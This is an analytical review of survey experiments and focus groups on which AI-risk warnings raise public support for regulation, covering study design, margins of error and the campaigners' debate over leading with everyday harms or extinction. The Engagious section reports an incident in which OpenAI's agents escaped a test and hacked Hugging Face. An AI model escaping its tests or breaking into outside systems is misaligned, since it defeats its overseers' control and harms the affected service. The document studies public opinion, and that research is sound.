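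The figures of 75 percent support for a single national policy and 57 percent opposition to blocking state laws are both accurate and compatible, because a voter can prefer national rules but want states to act while there are none. TechNet's question did not offer that view as an option. Responses shifted by only four points after TechNet presented many one-sided statements, so the choice it offered probably affected the result far more than those statements did.

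### An experiment to separate the effects

A randomised survey experiment could separate the effect of the danger a question mentions from the effect of the arguments it includes. Every version would describe the same policy, which would make sense for either danger, such as a law requiring companies to test their most powerful AI systems before release. In the misuse version, the tests would check whether criminals or terrorists could use a system to cause mass deaths, and in the loss-of-control version, they would check whether a system could escape human control and cause mass deaths.

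Half of the people who saw each version would also read that opponents think the tests would slow innovation and give the government too much power. Each person would see only one of the four versions and would say whether they support or oppose the law. Message experiments give people a warning to read first, whereas this one would change only the policy question itself. The results might look like these invented figures:

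| Support for the law | No counterargument | With counterargument |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse version | 80% | 70% |
| Control version | 82% | 72% |

Here the counterargument lowers support by 10 points, and mentioning control instead of misuse raises it by only 2. A reader who compared only the control version without a counterargument and the misuse version with one would see a 12-point gap (82 minus 70) and might attribute all of it to fear of losing control. Readers could easily make that comparison from AIPI's published items.

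Suppose instead that support for the control version fell by 20 points, to 62 percent, when voters read the counterargument, while support for the misuse version fell by 10. A campaign for the law would probably most want to know that control would then be the less popular reason in a real debate, despite being slightly more popular when nobody objected.

A sample of AIPI's size would be too small for this. With 1,007 people and the same loss of precision from weighting, the margin of error on the overall difference between misuse and control would be about 7 points. The margin on the difference in how much the counterargument lowers support for each version would be about 15 points, so even the second invented result could be due to chance. With 4,000 people, the margins would fall to about 4 and 7 points.

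Researchers could then test the agree/disagree format by giving it to half of each group. They could also repeat the experiment with a different policy, such as licences for AI developers, because which danger is more persuasive may depend on the policy.

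## Experiments on which warnings raise support

People who see more risk in AI tend to want more restrictions on it, but only an experiment can show whether a warning raises support for restrictions. Researchers show the warning to a randomly chosen part of a sample and compare that group's answers with the rest of the sample's.

Some of these experiments measure worry, or how likely people think a disaster is. Others measure support for a policy, and a few measure willingness to act, for instance by signing a petition. A warning can change one of these without changing the rest. For example, someone who already supports a safety law may become more worried after reading about a runaway AI system, without becoming more supportive of the law or more willing to campaign for it.

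### Headlines about extinction and about present harms

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran the largest experiments on worry, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 10,800 people through Prolific for three studies in February, May and June 2024. All were Americans except 1,500 Britons in the May study.

The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. Three groups each read a short opening text and five news headlines on one topic: AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. The fourth group read no headlines. To keep the style the same, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of *The New York Times*.

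The table shows how the ratings of people who read about existential risk differed from those of people who read nothing.

| Rating | February or May | June |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 (could be chance) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36 (could be chance) | +0.07 (could be chance) |
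| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11 (could be chance) |

The existential headlines raised people's ratings of how capable AI is of causing catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. In the June study, which used a ten-point scale for the same question, ratings rose by 0.31 points. That rise is only about half as large relative to the scale, and it could be due to chance.

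Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to know whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, as some critics claim. The only result in the table that suggests it does is the fall of 0.42 points in how serious people thought immediate harms would be. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and if none were true, about three would still pass the usual test by chance (69 × 0.05). So they also applied a stricter test, which this result narrowly failed. In June the estimate was slightly positive, with a margin of error of about 0.29 points, judging by its p-value. A fall of more than about 0.2 points therefore looks unlikely.

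This is fairly good evidence that stories about extinction don't displace other worries. In every group, people still thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. But the comparison group read nothing, so some of the rise in perceived risk may come from reading anything about AI. The ratings also measure what people think AI could do, which is close to what worries them but not the same.

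In the first two studies, Hoes and Gilardi measured perceived risk, but they also asked people whether they supported AI policies and gave them a petition for responsible AI development. The article's main results include no estimates for policy support or petition signing, so they don't show that the headlines persuaded anyone to support regulation.

### Experiments that measured support for policies

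Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, tested texts and pictures in a nationally representative American survey that asked about developing, funding and banning AI. People who read a text presenting AI as social progress supported the technology more than people who read one presenting it as a Pandora's box, a source of trouble that can't be undone. Frightening pictures alone had no effect. The hopeful text may have raised support by as much as the warning lowered it, so the difference between the two groups doesn't show how much effect the warning had.

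Warnings about everyday harms can also change policy views. In an online experiment about AI's effect on the environment, Brodeur found that negative messages increased support for regulation and reduced support for government subsidies to adopt AI-enabled technology. It made little difference whether the message came from a scientist or a journalist.

A pilot experiment by Noah Wilson, who argues for a mass movement on AI safety, produced much higher figures. After participants spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic AI risks, 79 percent said they were more concerned, and 80 percent said they were more supportive of federal regulation. Most of these people reported a moderate change; only 21 percent were "much more concerned" and 32 percent "much more supportive".

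These percentages come from people's own judgements of how their minds had changed. Someone who has just read a warning can easily guess which answer the researcher hopes for, and people are poor at remembering exactly what they thought a few minutes earlier. Comparing randomly assigned groups avoids both problems because nobody has to report a change.

### Experiments that measured willingness to act

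In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, who want to mobilise the public behind AI regulation, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans (*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025). There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Respondents compared messages by how strongly each would move them to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a politician.

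Each respondent answered 15 questions. Every question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the respondent picked the strongest and the weakest. A simple way to score a message in this kind of test is

score = (times picked as strongest − times picked as weakest) / times shown

Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well. People more often picked messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the weakest, and existential risk scored lowest. The average for mental health would have been about zero without one unpopular message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real.

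Each message appeared about 3,500 times, so chance is a minor problem. The main limit is that the scores are purely relative. Every question produces one strongest and one weakest message, so the scores across all 18 must average around zero. Some messages would score below zero whether every message made people far more willing to act or none had any effect. The test also had no comparison group that saw no message. It can therefore rank existential risk below jobs, but it can't show that warning people about existential risk fails.

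Trippenbach and colleagues also overstate the ranking in their summary, where they call existential risk the weakest theme in every demographic group. In their detailed results, it was worst or second worst in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

People may also be wrong about how they would behave. In the researchers' focus groups, participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely thought of political action as a response to the danger to their own job, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A message about jobs could therefore do best in this kind of test and still produce few letters to Congress.

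Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, included a real action in its trial of March 2026. The trial was randomised and preregistered, and 3,467 British adults took part. They read about harms from AI, and the lab measured how willing they were to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology entrepreneur on the forum LessWrong, gives four of the scores:

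| Harm | Mobilisation score |
|---|---|
| Environmental damage | 100 |
| Job loss | 58 |
| Harm to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

Extinction was the least mobilising harm in the trial. The essay includes no score for misuse, or for loss of control that stops short of extinction. The lab also planned to test AI warfare and surveillance, according to *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, its funding proposal for the research on Manifund. Both can involve misuse, so their scores would be the most useful for comparing the two fears.

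A top score of exactly 100 suggests that the lab set the most mobilising harm at 100 and scaled the others against it. If so, a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14 percent of people would act. Reading about extinction may even have made people more willing to act, though by much less than reading about environmental damage did.

More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. That is an impressive level of action, but to measure the effect of a warning, we would need to compare the signing rates of people who read about each harm with the rate among people who read about none. The proposal included eight conditions. If participants were divided equally among them, each group had about 430 people, and the signing rates of two groups would have to differ by about 6 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

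Anger was the only emotion that predicted action in the trial. This link is a correlation, and people already inclined to protest may also be quicker to get angry.

Job loss ranked first in the American test but well behind environmental damage in the British trial. The American test had no environmental messages, so these results don't necessarily mean that Americans and Britons differ. Extinction ranked last in both studies, which used different methods in different countries, so that result probably wasn't caused by the design of either study.

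### A real incident in the focus groups

*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious, reports on focus groups of American conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Engagious held the first round in late July 2026 and the second in mid-August. In a dial test, participants turn a dial up or down while they listen to a script, which shows how they react to each sentence.

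In the first round, participants supported six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe:

- testing of AI systems by the Department of Energy
- mandatory reports from AI companies on worrying incidents
- a "kill switch" for use in a crisis
- stronger export controls on AI chips
- state safety laws if Congress does nothing
- a greater say for citizens over data centres

The first-round script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies, to make catastrophe seem plausible. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of how OpenAI's agents had escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. The firm describes the persuasive effect as sizable and concludes that a real example made the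 catastrophic risks believable.

That is a plausible explanation, but the two rounds differed in other ways. The second script also dropped the argument that AI makes people dumber, which had done poorly, and argued instead that AI is dehumanising. It acknowledged that the danger sounds like science fiction. The second round took place two to three weeks later, and its participants may have been easier to persuade from the start. Engagious didn't assign people to the two scripts at random, which would tend to even out differences between them in a large sample, so even with thousands of participants the comparison couldn't show how much of the change came from the incident.

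Small numbers would be a problem even with random assignment. Suppose that each round had 32 people in four groups of eight, and that the share who found catastrophe plausible rose from 50 to 75 percent. The margin of error on that 25-point rise would be about 23 points if everyone had answered independently. But people in a focus group hear each other's opinions, and one forceful speaker can sway a whole table. The usual correction is

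design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the size of each group and ρ (rho) measures how alike the answers within a group are, from 0 to 1. With groups of eight and a ρ of 0.2, the design effect is 2.4, and the margin grows to about 36 points. The true effect could then be zero or more than twice as large as it seemed.

Focus groups are better at showing why people react as they do. Engagious learned, for example, that conservatives were more receptive to specific measures than to "more regulation" in general, because they mistrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals worried that companies would ignore the rules. A campaign could use such findings to write messages, then test the messages in a randomised experiment.

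### Misuse against autonomous AI

None of these studies compares a warning about misuse with an equally severe warning about autonomous AI. The Engagious script put both in one passage, which described people causing a catastrophe with AI, people using AI to gain control over others, and AI threatening humans "all-by-itself". Participants who found the passage convincing may have responded to any of the three.

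Hoes and Gilardi come somewhat closer to comparing autonomous AI with human misuse, since they associate existential risk with AI systems that elude human control. But they compare that risk with a category that combines everyday harms, such as bias, with misuse, such as deepfake pornography.

In the test by Trippenbach and colleagues, messages about weapons of mass destruction outscored those about existential risk. The weapons theme is mostly about misuse, while people usually associate existential risk with loss of control. The weapons messages appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents, which the researchers attribute to a concern with security. They also suspect that world events at the time raised the scores. Weapons are also more familiar than human extinction, and people can picture an attack that leaves survivors. The gap may therefore have little to do with whether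 humans or machines are to blame.

Extinction is also extreme, seems remote, and is something nobody has experienced, and each of these features could put people off. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate how fast exponential growth can be, and engage poorly with dangers they can't relate to their own lives. They acknowledge that they inferred these explanations from research on other subjects and did not test them for AI.

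If the main obstacle is that the threat seems remote, a concrete warning about autonomous AI might work well. The Hugging Face incident fits that idea, because it involved agents acting on their own and seems to have persuaded people whom the company leaders had not. An incident in which criminals used AI might have persuaded them just as much, but Engagious didn't test one.

In a survey experiment reported in FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), the two most effective definitions of AI helped people understand that it detects patterns in data, and made them focus less on AI as sentient or conscious. A campaign that explains AI this way might lead people to see it as mere software, which could weaken warnings about autonomous AI more than warnings about misuse. That is a guess, because the experiment concerned people's understanding of AI and not their fears.

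### The dispute over which warning to lead with

Campaigners who want safeguards against AI catastrophe disagree about whether their warnings should start with it. Trippenbach and colleagues argue for starting with everyday harms. They think lobbyists and officials decide policy when the public ranks an issue low, so campaigners first have to get voters to care about AI, and warnings about jobs and children do that better than warnings about extinction. The resulting laws could also protect against larger dangers. For example, a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot might lead legislators to require safety tests before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers.

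*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* makes a similar case from British history. Molly Russell's father spoke publicly about the harmful content that Instagram's algorithm had shown her before her death. The Online Safety Act that followed went well beyond her case, with age checks, duties to moderate content, and a framework that ministers can extend. The piece also compares the largest protest by PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk, with a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. About 300 people attended the protest, while the petition collected more than 1,800 signatures. That comparison is weak, because signing a petition takes much less time than joining a march in London.

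The main objection is that support won by warning about everyday harms may not extend to policies aimed at preventing catastrophe. A parent who joined a campaign over chatbots and children might be satisfied with an age limit and stop campaigning. Even a law requiring safety tests might do little to prevent a catastrophe, since a regulator that checks how chatbots talk to teenagers wouldn't necessarily have the staff or powers to check whether a model can break into computer networks.

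Supporters of the strategy take this objection seriously. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that campaigns could stall at symbolic measures or provoke industry into portraying the whole subject as a moral panic. The LessWrong essay calls the overlap between everyday safeguards and policy on the most advanced AI the least proven part of the argument. A member of Social Change Lab observed in Waging Nonviolence (2025) that protests over specific harms, such as a wrongful arrest in Detroit after a facial recognition error, had stayed local and not grown into action on larger risks.

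The two sides could settle part of their disagreement by measuring whether a message about an everyday harm raises support for a policy meant to prevent catastrophe. None of the published results covered here measures this. Trippenbach and colleagues asked which messages would make people act, but not which laws they would act for. Social Change Lab's petition was for AI regulation in general, so a signature doesn't show whether the person wanted cleaner data centres or limits on the most powerful models.

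Some people cite Hoes and Gilardi as evidence that there is no need to choose between warning about extinction and warning about everyday harms. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, treats their findings as a refutation of the claim that existential risk distracts from other harms. Gilardi also said in a University of Zurich press release that the debate shouldn't be "either-or". But the finding is about how reading about extinction affects everyday worries. The strategy of leading with everyday harms depends on how, if at all, reading about those harms affects concern about catastrophe. The researchers had a group read about immediate harms and published their data, so anyone could calculate this without a new survey.

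Sources also disagree about whether warnings of catastrophe have already failed. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that concern about loss of control fell from 67 to 36 percent in two years, citing the Seismic Foundation's survey in five countries. Trippenbach and colleagues cite the same survey but describe concern as steady at around 60 percent. The reported fall is doubtful because two of them work for the foundation and are closer to the data.

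Campaigners may not need to frighten people about catastrophe to win their approval for safeguards. The first round of focus groups suggests this, and in AIPI's June 2026 poll, 86 percent of voters agreed with a guaranteed "off switch" without reading a warning first. Messages can't raise approval much when it is already that high. Getting people to care enough to act is harder, as only 6 percent of voters in Jain's poll named AI as one of their two most important issues.

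Engagious recommends using both kinds of warning, starting with everyday harms such as job loss, then describing the Hugging Face incident, and then turning to catastrophe and the laws that might prevent it. The firm expected present worries to make listeners more willing to hear about future ones. It didn't try the opposite order, so the incident might have persuaded people just as well if it had come first.
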